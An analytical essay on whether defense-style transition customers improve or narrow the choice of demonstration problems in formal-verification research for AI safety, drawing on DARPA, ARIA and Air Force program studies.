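# Transition customers and the choice of demonstrations in verification research for AI safety

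## What a transition customer is, and how to tell whether one helped

A transition customer is the military or industrial organization that a research program expects to adopt its result. American defense programs often look for one early. *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's program managers, reproduces advice that finding such a partner at the start of planning is critical when a prototype is meant for operational use.

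The practice is relevant to AI safety, where a number of projects now try to prove mathematically that AI systems, or the software around them, are safe. Each project has to choose something to demonstrate its methods on. A waiting customer's needs may settle that choice, and the worry is that a project without a customer may drift toward demonstrations that persuade funders but have little to do with the most capable AI models. The contrast between defense programs and AI safety projects is not that sharp, because some defense programs cared less about customers than this worry assumes, and at least one large provable-safety program looked for customers from the start.

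### Formal verification in one small example

Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified programs, illustrates the parts with linear search, a program that looks through a list *a* of *n* items for a value *x*. It returns the position of a match, or −1 if there is none. A programmer would normally test it on a few lists. A specification covers every list at once:

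- if the result *r* is not −1, then 0 ≤ *r* < *n* and *a*[*r*] = *x*;
- if the result is −1, then *a*[*i*] ≠ *x* for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

Each line creates a proof obligation, a claim that must be proved. The second line takes some work to prove, usually by finding a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, in this case "no item before position *i* equals *x*". It holds at *i* = 0 because nothing comes before the first item. Each pass preserves it because the program moves on only when *a*[*i*] ≠ *x*. When *i* reaches *n*, the statement is the second line of the specification. A separate obligation is to show that the loop ends, which it does because *n* − *i* shrinks on every pass.

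The example also has two weaknesses. If the second line of the specification were missing, a program that always returns −1 without looking at the list could be proved correct. The proof also holds only if no other program changes the list during the search. Real systems have both problems on a much larger scale.

In the general form given by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a verifier takes a model of the system *S*, a model of its environment *E*, and a property Φ, and answers yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the core claim as *M* ⊨ *P*, read "*M* satisfies *P*", and adds the environment to the formula to make the assumptions explicit. A "yes" holds only for a particular *E* and Φ, and most of what can go wrong with a demonstration involves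 one of those two.

### The agencies and the field

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was founded in 1958. In a study of its own record, DARPA (1997) says its task includes high-payoff work that is too risky for anyone else in the military to pursue. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder of ambitious research. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* program aims to verify critical systems with the help of AI agents.

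Provable AI safety research aims to give AI systems, or systems built with AI, safety guarantees backed by proof or by quantified bounds. Bounds matter because researchers often can't prove outright that a system is safe. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that sets out ARIA's program, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

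### What counts as transition

Agencies define technology transition differently, which can change whether a project counts as a success. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, defines it as the migration of new technologies from research to military users. GAO found DARPA's own definitions so inconsistent that it could not reliably report how often the agency achieved transition. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) highlights one case from the review, research on keeping algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development, while GAO counted it as a failure to transition because the funding had ended.

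Other definitions differ on the same question. IWTSD's *Technology Transition Handbook* (2022), from a Defense Department office for irregular warfare, counts a product as transitioned if another organization takes it for use or further development, or if it reaches the commercial market, appears in a government purchasing catalogue, or enters a government acquisition program from which users can easily get it. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) is stricter. It defines transition as insertion into a military system and treats the adopting service's spending of its own money as the evidence, though it sometimes gives credit for entry into a large development program.

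The broad sense of "transition" is more useful for comparing programs. In this sense, a technology transitions when it passes from a research program to an organization that will use it or develop it further. Richardson's money test then gives good evidence of how serious the transition was. A catalogue entry that nobody orders from is weak evidence.

A transition customer can be a purchasing office, a company or a military laboratory, whether or not it helped pay for the original research. It need not be the armed service that finally fields the product. Richardson traces three routes out of DARPA, which differ in who pays next. On one, a service's purchasing organization funds the insertion directly. On another, a company spends significant money of its own on the product before selling it to a service. On the third, a military laboratory uses its research budget to develop the technology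 further.

A defense program does not automatically have a transition customer. DARPA wrote in 1997 that people had historically measured its success by the technology that reached US forces. But GAO found in 2015 that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it largely to individual program managers.

A signed agreement with a customer can mean little. The advice that DAU reproduces recommends signing one within a project's first year, and says the transition plan should include any tests or demonstrations the partner requires. But the Department of Defense's *Interactions Among the Warfighter, Science & Technology, and Acquisition Communities* (2015) describes such agreements as non-binding. It also distinguishes "technology pull", where researchers respond to a known military need, from "technology push", where technologists see a possible use before anyone has stated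 a need. A customer that joins a push project may have no problem of its own for the researchers to solve.

The demonstration domain is the system and task on which a program chooses to show that its methods work. It may or may not belong to the customer. Some programs begin on an experimental platform, which is an open system that every researcher can study and modify, and then apply the methods to a transition platform, which is a real, restricted system that belongs to a customer.

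### Funder, customer, end user, evaluator

Four roles are easy to confuse. The funder pays for the research, the customer takes up the result, the end user operates it, and the evaluator judges whether it works. (In defense jargon, the researchers are the "performers.") Guidance from the Department of Defense (2016) for one of its innovation funds lists operators and the acquisition customer as separate parties. The distinction matters because the office that buys a radio and the soldier who carries it may want different things from it.

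In HACMS, the program behind DARPA's verified helicopter, the agency paid for the work, Boeing's aircraft served as the larger test system, a "red team" of hired attackers evaluated the work, and test pilots flew the result, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. None of these roles proves that the program had a demanding customer. A red team's failure to break in, for example, is evidence of the work's quality but doesn't show that any organization wanted it.

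Confusing a funder with a customer is the most harmful mistake, because funders can be demanding too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, rules out projects with "no plausible deployment path" and gives the program team approval over each choice of target. If a team drops a toy problem to satisfy that rule, the funder imposed the discipline. Customers are less necessary if funders can do the same job.

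### Did the customer discipline the choice of problem?

Three questions can be put to any program that had a customer.

1. **Did the customer exclude or change a problem?** The best evidence is a dated change of target that someone can trace to the customer's objection. Praise from the customer for a target the researchers had already picked is much weaker. Some influence will stay invisible, because researchers who know their customer may never write down the ideas they expect it to reject. A missing record therefore counts against the claim without refuting it.

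2. **Did the customer's system impose constraints that the researchers had not chosen?** Researchers who build their own test system tend to build one that suits their methods. A customer's system arrives with old code, equipment it has to work with, and certification rules. ARIA notes that legacy code and the need to keep running make critical infrastructure hard to change, and for that reason favors components that operators can fit to existing systems. The thing to look for is a constraint that made the proof harder and that the researchers could not remove by simplifying the problem.

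3. **Did the customer use the result after research funding ended?** Continued spending by the customer is the clearest sign. Use has to mean use, though. A press release or a successful flight under the research contract would not qualify.

A customer can pass some of these tests and fail others. It might adopt a tool it had no part in shaping, which would pass the third test but show nothing about problem choice. Or it might reshape the research thoroughly and then lose the budget to adopt the result. The first two tests matter more for judging whether customers improve the choice of problems, while the third mostly helps to tell a customer with a real need from one that only lent its name. None of the three shows that the change was for the better, since a customer can push researchers toward a problem that matters to nobody else.

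### Does the demonstration carry over?

A second set of tests is therefore needed for generalization, meaning how well a method shown in one domain works on another system that has its own size, properties and environment. The questions for these tests come almost directly from the three inputs that Seshia and colleagues describe.

1. **Can the property be stated for the new system?** For linear search it took two lines. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and have no ready answer. That part is a learned component, one whose behavior comes from training and not from written code. Their suggestion is to specify the whole car instead, for example by requiring a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This helps where the harm is physical and measurable.

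2. **Does the method run at the new system's size?** ARIA puts the cost of verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year. AI is changing that price. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with largely automated proof, and for 27% of those in Lean, where proofs need more explicit steps. Any answer to the size question now needs a date attached. It also needs a kind of system attached, because a method that copes with more lines of code may be no use on a neural network, which has no lines to reason about in that sense.

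3. **Do the assumptions about environment and attacker still hold?** In older successes of verification, such as device drivers, the boundary between system and environment was well defined. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables. A model loose enough to allow for everything produces so many false alarms that the verifier becomes useless. Security adds an opponent who looks for the gaps. ARIA warns that the threat model may omit real attack paths and that the trusted computing base, the parts a proof takes on trust, may fail in deployment. One of its suggested targets, software that decides which devices may join a private network, takes both the encrypted connection and the issuing of identities as given. A corrupt identity office would defeat it without any error in the proof.

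A sound proof holds against any attacker who stays within its assumptions, however skilled. But more skilled attackers are better at finding flaws outside those assumptions, in the compiler, the processor or the proof checker. A demonstration that survived human attackers may therefore need to be reassessed when attackers have strong AI, even if the verified code hasn't changed.

Ammann describes the frontier of verification along two axes, which only partly match these tests. "Scope" is the range of systems that researchers can model and verify, which is close to the first test but also includes modeling environments. "Scale" means closeness to deployment rather than size, and runs from toy examples to software that survives change and attack. A program could advance far on Ammann's scale within one domain even if its method works in no other.

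### The model and the machinery around it

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with its inference stack, the software and hardware that run the trained model and serve its outputs. Proofs can target the model's behavior, meaning what it writes or does in response to its inputs, or the stack, which is a very different target. ARIA lists properties that someone might prove about the stack: that the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the users' prompts and the outputs stay confidential and unaltered, that one client's data cannot leak to another, and that clients share computing power safely.

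*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) made an early version of this distinction. It said that developers should be able to build AI on verified software and also to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves, particularly where guarantees about separate components combine into guarantees about the whole. Large language models have few components that can be verified separately, because their behavior comes from billions of trained parameters acting together.

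So a demonstration on an operating system or a helicopter's computer may carry over to the inference stack fairly well. The properties to prove are familiar, mainly isolation and integrity, and the stack is largely ordinary code, though there is a lot of it. The same demonstration may fail the first test outright for the model's behavior. Nobody has a two-line specification for "does not deceive the user", and the model's environment is whatever people and other programs choose to send it. Proof that the weights are exactly the ones the developer trained is useful, but a model with those weights can still give dangerous advice.

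Some properties of the stack do limit what bad behavior can lead to. A proof might establish that a model's programs can reach the outside world only through one monitored channel, whatever the model outputs. That would be the kind of whole-system guarantee Seshia and colleagues recommend, and it needs no theory of why the model acts as it does. But it works only for harms the stack can detect, such as a forbidden network connection. The stack can't detect harm that lies in the meaning of a message, so it would let a lie through the permitted channel.

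## Theory: why a customer might improve the choice of problem, or narrow it

A research program needs a problem that matters and that its researchers can solve with the time and money they have. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) calls this choice one of the greatest challenges in setting up a successful program. Many verification problems meet only one of these conditions. For example, researchers can prove a linear search correct but few people want that proof, while many people would like proof that a language model is honest but nobody can write the specification. A customer might help researchers find problems that meet both conditions, or it might steer them toward the problems that matter to it.

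### How DARPA picks problems

In the typical process that Cheney and Van Atta describe, the Department of Defense supplies information about useful new capabilities, and researchers supply information about what is technically possible. A DARPA program manager combines the two into a proposal and has to win over an office director and then the agency's director. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions for this purpose. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still applies them to every proposed program. In paraphrase, they are:

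1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what would change if it succeeded?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams", halfway and at the end, will show whether it worked?

"Who cares?" comes closest to asking for a customer. Speculative Technologies' *Transition Manager Job Description*, from an organization that runs research programs, interprets it as "who will care when the program is completed" and compares answering it to a startup's search for customers. But a program manager can also answer in general terms, for example by saying that everyone benefits from safe software. Similarly, researchers can answer the question about exams with an exam that their method is sure to pass.

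DARPA later added a requirement for customer involvement, which Cheney and Van Atta see as a sign of organizational learning. Programs still began in many ways. One program, on topological data analysis, which uses the mathematics of shapes to find patterns in large data sets, grew out of a Stanford mathematician's ideas. Its relevance to counterterrorism helped get it approved, but no military unit had asked for it.

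### The argument for discipline

A customer may improve the choice of problem because it knows about constraints that technical expertise alone does not reveal. *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), by a former Director of Defense Research and Engineering, argues that a new capability has to work within the customer's existing processes, systems and perhaps culture. DARPA learns about these constraints from officers who serve at the agency and then return to their branch, from projects that the services help to fund, and from military evaluations of its prototypes. The newer American agencies for energy and health research, which copied DARPA's model, are further from their customers because utilities and hospitals are outside the departments that run the agencies. Researchers who hear about a constraint early can still change the target, but after the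 demonstration it mostly becomes a reason not to adopt the result.

The customer also suffers many of the consequences of failure. A funder that backs a weak demonstration loses the grant money and perhaps some reputation. An air force that installs a flawed flight computer has to fly with it, so it has a strong reason to ask about the cases the demonstration left out.

Finally, the customer can refuse the result, which gives them leverage over the choice of system, specification and assumed environment. This matters a lot in verification, because researchers who control all three can nearly always arrange a success.

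Have Blue, the DARPA program that built the first prototype stealth aircraft, shows how refusing to proceed without a customer can change what a demonstration has to show. By the summer of 1975, two companies had credible designs for an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Heilmeier and his staff decided that only a flight demonstration would make the results convincing. Heilmeier also refused to proceed without the Air Force's backing, because only the Air Force could turn the aircraft into a weapon. The Air Force expected stealth to reduce performance too much. The prototype therefore had to do more than evade radar, and Cheney and Van Atta report that it also had to meet realistic operational requirements. It flew in 1977, and by 1990 the Air Force had deployed 59 of the resulting F-117A aircraft.

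Not every customer will improve the choice of problem. In *DARPA—The Innovation Icon*, Windham and Van Atta (2019) attribute part of DARPA's success to technically sophisticated, well-funded customers. A customer without expertise may be as easy to impress as a funder, and one that has committed no money loses little by approving a demonstration without examining it closely.

It is also disputed whether the customer is what matters. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) discusses the economist David Mowery's claim that having the military as a "single customer" was essential to DARPA's success. It replies that the military is now a small part of the market for many technologies it needs, such as microprocessors, and that its clear mission matters more than its role as a buyer. One of the paper's examples suggests how a mission could discipline research without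 a single customer. In 2010 ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, made a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour a condition of funding in an electricity storage program, and industry later adopted that figure as its own benchmark. No single customer had to enforce it, because anyone could see what a battery cost. It is hard to think of a comparable number for the safety of a language model, so this substitute for a customer is less promising for provable AI safety.

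When the British government was planning the agency that became ARIA, a House of Commons committee said that questions about its remit would be much simpler if it served a clear "client", most likely a government department. Times Higher Education's *Ministers must set out remit of 'high risk' research funder* (2021) quotes the committee's description of the plan as "a brand in search of a product". Slides by Fuchs (2019) list the lack of a public customer as one of the difficulties of the DARPA model, but that difficulty concerns getting technology to market rather than choosing the problem.

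### The argument against

A customer usually wants its present problem solved soon. Windham and Van Atta argue that an agency like DARPA needs real independence because it will otherwise face pressure to work on short-term, incremental projects.

Have Blue also supports the view that a customer can narrow the choice of problem. The idea of a stealthy combat aircraft came from a civilian official in the Pentagon. The Air Force had not pursued it because it conflicted with the service's priorities, and agreed to help only after being promised that the money would not come out of its existing programs, especially the F-16 fighter. If the Air Force, as the customer, had chosen the problem, there would probably have been no stealth program. It was useful as a skeptic after others had chosen.

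Cheney and Van Atta found a similar pattern in several of their cases, where the Office of the Secretary of Defense pushed for new systems and the services tended to resist. The military historian John Chambers, whom *The DARPA Model* cites, claims more broadly that few of the weapons that transformed twentieth-century warfare came from a specific military request. This is weaker evidence against customers than it may seem, because a service that didn't ask for a technology can still improve it by making demands later.

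Customers may also favor whatever fits the way they already buy things. Assault Breaker, a DARPA program that began in 1978, linked airborne radar, long-range missiles and guided submunitions to destroy targets far behind the front. The Army and the Air Force were each developing some of the pieces. According to Cheney and Van Atta, combining them into one system largely went against the services' separate cultures and priorities, and DARPA had to push for it. A similar problem can arise in verification when a property depends on several suppliers' components, since each supplier may want proofs only about its own.

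Customers have the most trouble recognizing problems that nobody is responsible for yet. At a 1994 conference, the historian I. B. Cohen retold a story by the physicist Karl Compton about lighthouses (transcript from CSPO, a science policy center). A nineteenth-century sponsor who wanted better lighthouses would have paid for research on fuels, wicks, mirrors and lenses, but not for the experiments on twitching frogs' legs or wires moving near magnets that led to electric current. Hindsight biases the story toward curiosity-driven research, because it leaves out the experiments that led nowhere. Still, it shows that a sensible customer can understand its own needs correctly and rule out the most valuable line of work.

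A customer may also turn down a technology that it later uses, so a refusal doesn't prove that the problem was badly chosen. DARPA's Amber drone flew in 1986, but only the CIA used it, in small numbers, and its maker went bankrupt for lack of military business. About a decade later, a modified version became the Predator, which American forces used extensively.

The claim that customers bear the consequences of failure has a further weakness when applied to AI. A bank that runs a language model would suffer badly if the model leaked the bank's data, but much less if the model helped a stranger attack a hospital. A bank's demands would therefore do much to encourage proofs about confidentiality but little to encourage proofs about harm to third parties.

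Having several customers can limit the narrowing. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, which studied DARPA's record of transition, notes that the agency sought a broad range of customers, while the military services' purchasing organizations usually deal with one or two groups of users. A method that has to work for both an aircraft maker and a network operator can rely less on the quirks of either system, but the program manager then has to understand both systems.

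Cheney and Van Atta's cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often customers help or hinder. Cheney and Van Atta chose the nine programs partly because information was easy to get, relied on a single interview for most of them, and warn that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures.

### Use and understanding

The disagreement over customers resembles an older one about whether practical aims damage science. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, wrote in 1945 that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". He also warned that applied work would drive out pure work wherever the two mixed. If he was right, any customer does some harm to research that aims at general understanding.

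The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk from 1994, answered that understanding and use are separate dimensions. Research can aim at either, both or neither:

| | Without use in mind | With use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Unnamed, but not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

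Pasteur studied microbes to understand disease at the deepest level he could, and also to deal with anthrax in cattle and spoilage in wine. Edison worked on electric lighting without pursuing the theory behind it. When he noticed an odd effect while heating a filament in a vacuum, he wrote it down and carried on. Stokes, crediting the economist Nathan Rosenberg, suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel prize for discovering the electron if he had investigated the effect.

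The difference between Pasteur's quadrant and Edison's matters for generalization. A team can get a good result by adjusting the proof of a customer's device until it goes through. Another team might also work out which features of the device made the proof possible, and could then identify other systems that have them. The customer has paid for the device and may see no reason to pay for the explanation. Azoulay and colleagues place DARPA-style agencies in Edison's quadrant, at the end where the use is still new, because they do not pursue understanding for its own sake. On that account, someone often has to ask separately for a demonstration to be generalized.

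Stokes doesn't argue that every project needs a customer. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, points out that many people who cite Stokes treat Pasteur's quadrant as the best, although Stokes ranked none of the quadrants above the others. A researcher can also have a use in mind without having a user who can reject the work.

### Selecting on a proxy: an illustration

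A small model makes the disagreement more precise. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real program.

Suppose a funder picks one of ten proposals. Each has a visible score, which might reflect how impressive the planned demonstration looks. Each also has an unseen generalization value, meaning how much the method would help on systems other than the one in the demonstration. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. A proposal with score *x* then has an expected generalization value of *rx*. The best of ten independent scores averages about 1.54, so the expected generalization value of the winner is

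1.54 × *r* standard deviations.

At *r* = 0.2 this comes to 0.31, and at *r* = 0.6 to 0.92. The winner is worse than the average proposal about 38% of the time at *r* = 0.2 and about 15% of the time at *r* = 0.6. Attracting more proposals helps much less than improving the score. The highest score among a hundred proposals averages about 2.51, which at *r* = 0.2 gives only 0.50.

In this model, the argument for discipline is that a customer raises *r*, because its objections lower the scores of proposals that merely look good. But if the customer also narrows the pool by admitting only proposals from its own field, and those generalize less well on average by *d* standard deviations, the expected value of the winner becomes 1.54*r* − *d*. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.6 adds about 0.62, so the customer does net harm if *d* is larger than that.

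A customer's effect also depends on which systems the method is supposed to generalize to. A helicopter maker might raise the correlation between a proposal's score and its value for other aircraft to 0.6. Suppose that value for other aircraft has a correlation of only one third with value for frontier AI, and that the score carries no further information about frontier AI. The correlation between the score and value for frontier AI is then 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2, which is no better than the low figure in the example. The correlation between value for aircraft and value for AI is probably higher than one third for the inference stack, and could be close to zero for the model's behavior.

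No one has measured *r*, either for customers' own fields or for frontier AI. Azoulay and colleagues explain that this would be difficult because the successes that matter most are rare and take longer to appear than funders can wait. The nearest data come from ARPA-E, where reviewers' average scores were only slightly correlated with selection. About half of the projects the agency funded between 2009 and 2015 had scored too low to win on scores alone. Its program directors apparently trusted their own judgment more than the reviewers' averages, but that judgment is also a proxy with an unknown *r*. And if a few projects produce most of the value, assuming a normal distribution understates the value of finding them.

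### Demonstrations meant to persuade

Impressing people is sometimes a reasonable purpose for a demonstration, although in the illustration it distracts from what the funder should want. Windham and Van Atta write that DARPA sees its job as "changing people's minds about what is possible", and ARIA has also said it aims to shift opinion. If experts believe that nobody can build a certain kind of system, a single working example refutes them, whether or not it is typical, cheap or useful to a customer. It may also attract other researchers, who then generalize the result.

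This defense holds only if the demonstration is an instance of the thing people doubted. Have Blue met that condition because people doubted stealthy combat aircraft, and the aircraft flew. A verified helicopter computer refutes the claim that nobody can verify software for a real aircraft, but even a good video of it gives almost no reason to reconsider to someone who doubts that a language model can be proved honest.

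A persuasive demonstration can also be informative. In the 2000s DARPA's director rejected a proposal for an AI assistant called CALO and demanded a focus on machine learning. The revised project graphed the system's performance with learning against what it would have been without learning. According to Cheney and Van Atta, that comparison helped sell the program. It also isolated what learning contributed. A provable-safety project could make a similar comparison by running the same attacks on a verified component and on the ordinary one it replaces.

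### What each argument predicts

If customers improve the choice of problem, their objections should have made targets harder in ways the researchers would not have chosen. Methods from programs with customers should also work more often on a second system the researchers did not pick. Programs without customers should more often demonstrate their methods on systems the researchers built themselves, with specifications that leave out the difficult properties.

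If customers mainly narrow the choice of problem, targets should drift toward the customer's existing equipment and near-term needs. Results may still enter service, but they should rarely spread beyond the original field, and work should stop when the customer's priorities change. New fields should more often begin in programs that had no customer at the start. Adoption by the original customer is consistent with both arguments, so the test between them is whether results are reused elsewhere. For AI safety, that means reuse on an inference stack or a frontier model.

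Azoulay and colleagues' emphasis on mission also implies that a demanding funder with measurable targets should do about as well without a customer. If the case for persuasion is right, people who had doubted the possibility should change their plans or spending after a successful demonstration, and other groups should take up the problem. Applause and a renewed grant would not be enough evidence, since a misleading demonstration could earn both.

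## Studies of many programs: what happens when a user is found early

Nobody appears to have measured how often an early customer helps verification research. That would require following many programs, including failures, and comparing those that had a user early with those that didn't. The nearest evidence comes from two reviews of DARPA's record, a quasi-experiment on Air Force research awards, and a survey of verified software in use.

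### Early demand and later adoption

GAO's 2015 review covered 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. Unable to compute a reliable transition rate for them, GAO drew a random sample of 10 programs and looked for what had contributed to success. It found four factors, which Nextgov lists as follows:

- military or commercial demand for the technology;
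- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest;
- collaboration with transition partners, such as potential government buyers or research institutions;
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered the first two the most important, and both were generally evident when a program started. The other two appeared once the work was under way.

This gives some support for finding a user early, but less than it may seem. Demand can exist before any particular organization has agreed to take the result, and GAO counted commercial as well as military demand. Collaboration with a partner is the factor closest to having a transition customer, and it came after DARPA had chosen the problem. The findings therefore fit the idea that customers help with adoption but have little influence on the choice of problem. Another factor, sustained interest, came from DARPA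 itself, which fits the view of Azoulay and colleagues that a clear mission can account for much of a program's success.

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors. The 150 programs also exclude any that DARPA abandoned, and the lack of a customer may have mattered most in those.

Transition was a secondary priority at DARPA, and GAO found that its leaders reviewed programs periodically but did not regularly assess their transition strategies. They also gave program managers little training in transition. DARPA stayed out of most of the Pentagon's transition schemes, saying their requirements were hard to meet within its usual three to five years per program. GAO recommended regular assessments of transition strategy, more training, and wider release of technical data. The Defense Department objected to much of this. According to Nextgov, its response called transition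 a "key focus" for DARPA and pointed to an office that had supported managers on it since 2013. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

DARPA's record doesn't show whether a policy of finding customers early would help programs. Whether a program had an early customer depended heavily on its manager, and managers who look for customers may also be better at running programs.

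A second GAO review found that half of 44 completed projects in the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program had transitioned. Having a committed military user at the start helped, and so did mature technology. The two effects are hard to separate because users commit more readily to something that nearly works.

Richardson's 2001 study for the Potomac Institute avoids part of the selection problem because it followed 18 programs that DARPA began in fiscal 1991, whether or not they succeeded. Twelve (67%) produced something that entered a fielded military system or a major development program. Richardson's benchmark from commercial product development was 18 to 25%. With only 18 programs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%.

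Nine of the 18 were either "insertion" programs, whose main goal was to get a product into use, or consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of those nine transitioned, compared with five of the other nine. The result favors programs that involve a user from the beginning, but only by two programs. The 12 programs that transitioned had less impact on average than DARPA's other products of the 1990s, which Richardson takes as a hint that the 1991 programs carried less risk.

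Richardson's more mundane explanation for the high rate is that the researchers searched more thoroughly. Their earlier list of DARPA's 1990s transitions had included only half of the products they found when they traced the 1991 programs one by one. If that is typical, a difference between two agencies' transition rates may mostly reflect which agency kept better records.

### The route a product takes

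According to Richardson, about 60% of the products that DARPA transitioned in the 1990s went directly to a military purchasing organization, another 30% went through a company, and 10% went through a military laboratory. Products that went through companies had the highest average impact, and those that went through laboratories had the lowest.

The result for companies is interesting because companies usually want more than one buyer, so they have a reason to prefer products that work in several places. But companies may simply have invested in the most promising technologies, and products on this route were already more mature when they left DARPA. The impact ratings are also subjective. Richardson's team assigned them on a three-point scale, under a contract with DARPA, and every product that transitioned got at least the lowest rating, "significant".

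A product can transition directly to a customer that opposed it, as two of Richardson's examples show. The Javelin antitank missile came out of a DARPA project that responded to a military need and involved the Army early. But the main obstacle was the Army's missile command, which preferred a competing design until a shoot-off settled the matter. DARPA also demonstrated a prototype of the M-16 rifle, but the Army's chief of staff preferred the heavier M-14. In 1963 the Secretary of Defense stopped production of the M-14 and spent the money on the new rifle. The transition route shows who paid for a product, but little about who chose the problem or whether the eventual user wanted it solved.

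Richardson also concludes that solutions to national-level problems are generally harder to develop and transition than solutions for a single, lower-level customer. The risks from frontier AI fall on the public and on many companies and agencies at once, so a well-chosen project in provable AI safety might have a poor transition record for that reason alone. A funder that ranked projects by transition would tend to avoid it. Richardson's conclusion is an informed judgment, since the report doesn't claim to have statistically valid data on why transitions failed, apart from the 1991 programs.

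### When the military writes the problem

In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) used a stronger research design to study a narrower question, whether the military should specify the problem at all. They studied the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies give small firms research contracts. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force describes what it wants in detail. In one, it asked for a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology that it thought the Air Force might need.

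Comparing winners with losers would be misleading, because the winners probably had better prospects anyway. Howell and colleagues therefore used a regression-discontinuity design, which relies on the way the Air Force picks winners:

1. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force adds up their scores.
2. The available budget determines the cutoff. Firms above it get an award and firms below it don't.
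3. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, apart from the award.
4. If later outcomes jump at the cutoff, the award is the likely cause.

In simplified form, the estimated equation is

*Y* = *β*₁ · Award + *β*₂ · (Award × Open) + controls + error.

*Y* is an outcome, such as whether the firm later won another defense contract. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 in an open competition and 0 in a conventional one. The effect of winning is therefore *β*₁ in a conventional competition and *β*₁ + *β*₂ in an open one. The controls include the firm's rank on either side of the cutoff, so that the gradual advantage of a better proposal isn't counted as an effect of the award. They also restrict the comparison to firms in the same competition.

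The design would fail if evaluators could move favored firms above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no bunching of firms just above the cutoff, and no jump there in any of 11 characteristics measured at the time of application.

The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. The researchers followed them through January 2023. Effects are in percentage points:

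| Outcome after the competition | Sample average | Winning a conventional award | Winning an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the small-business program | 16.6% | −8.6 (not significant) | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | No significant effect | About 12 more than conventional |
| Patent | 11.2% | Negative (weakly significant) | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | No significant effect | +7.0 |
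| More than one further small-business award | 3.1% | Up by about three times the average (weakly significant) | No effect |

Winning an open award made firms more likely to sell to the military, while winning a conventional one mainly made them more likely to win further small-business awards. The direction of this difference is better established than its size, because the gap for defense contracts is 20 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 39.

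Open competitions attracted different firms, including more with venture capital. But even among 507 firms that had applied to conventional competitions before trying an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a defense contract by 15 or 16 percentage points, so the difference in firms doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Howell and colleagues also compared conventional topics with each other, counting a topic as more specific if its proposals were more similar. Winning increased patents more in less specific topics. It also increased defense contracts more, but that difference was only weakly significant, and it lost significance once the researchers controlled for the firms' age, size and technology.

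These results are evidence against letting the military define the problem narrowly. They are weaker evidence against involving customers, because most of the conventional topics came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, not from the units or purchasing offices that would use the product. A laboratory may be worse at judging what pilots need than either the pilots or the firms.

The measure of adoption is also loose, because it counts any later defense contract over $50,000 outside the small-business program, even for a different technology. Aevum, a firm that designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract two months later. A study lasting a few months is very unlikely to have produced the rocket. The award may have helped Aevum show the Air Force what it already had, which is useful but isn't evidence about research. One of the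 paper's four authors also worked for the Air Force, and another was an unpaid government employee while doing the research.

### Open competitions still involved a customer

Firms in the open competitions could choose their own problem but were expected to look for a military user. According to Howell and colleagues, the first phase aimed to show that a product was feasible with an Air Force partner that might buy it. In a 2020 call for proposals, *AF X20.2 CSO*, the U.S. Air Force invited technologies "with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need" and attached a template for a customer memorandum. In another solicitation that year, it treated a signed memorandum as evidence that the need was relevant and specific, but gave more weight to commercial potential.

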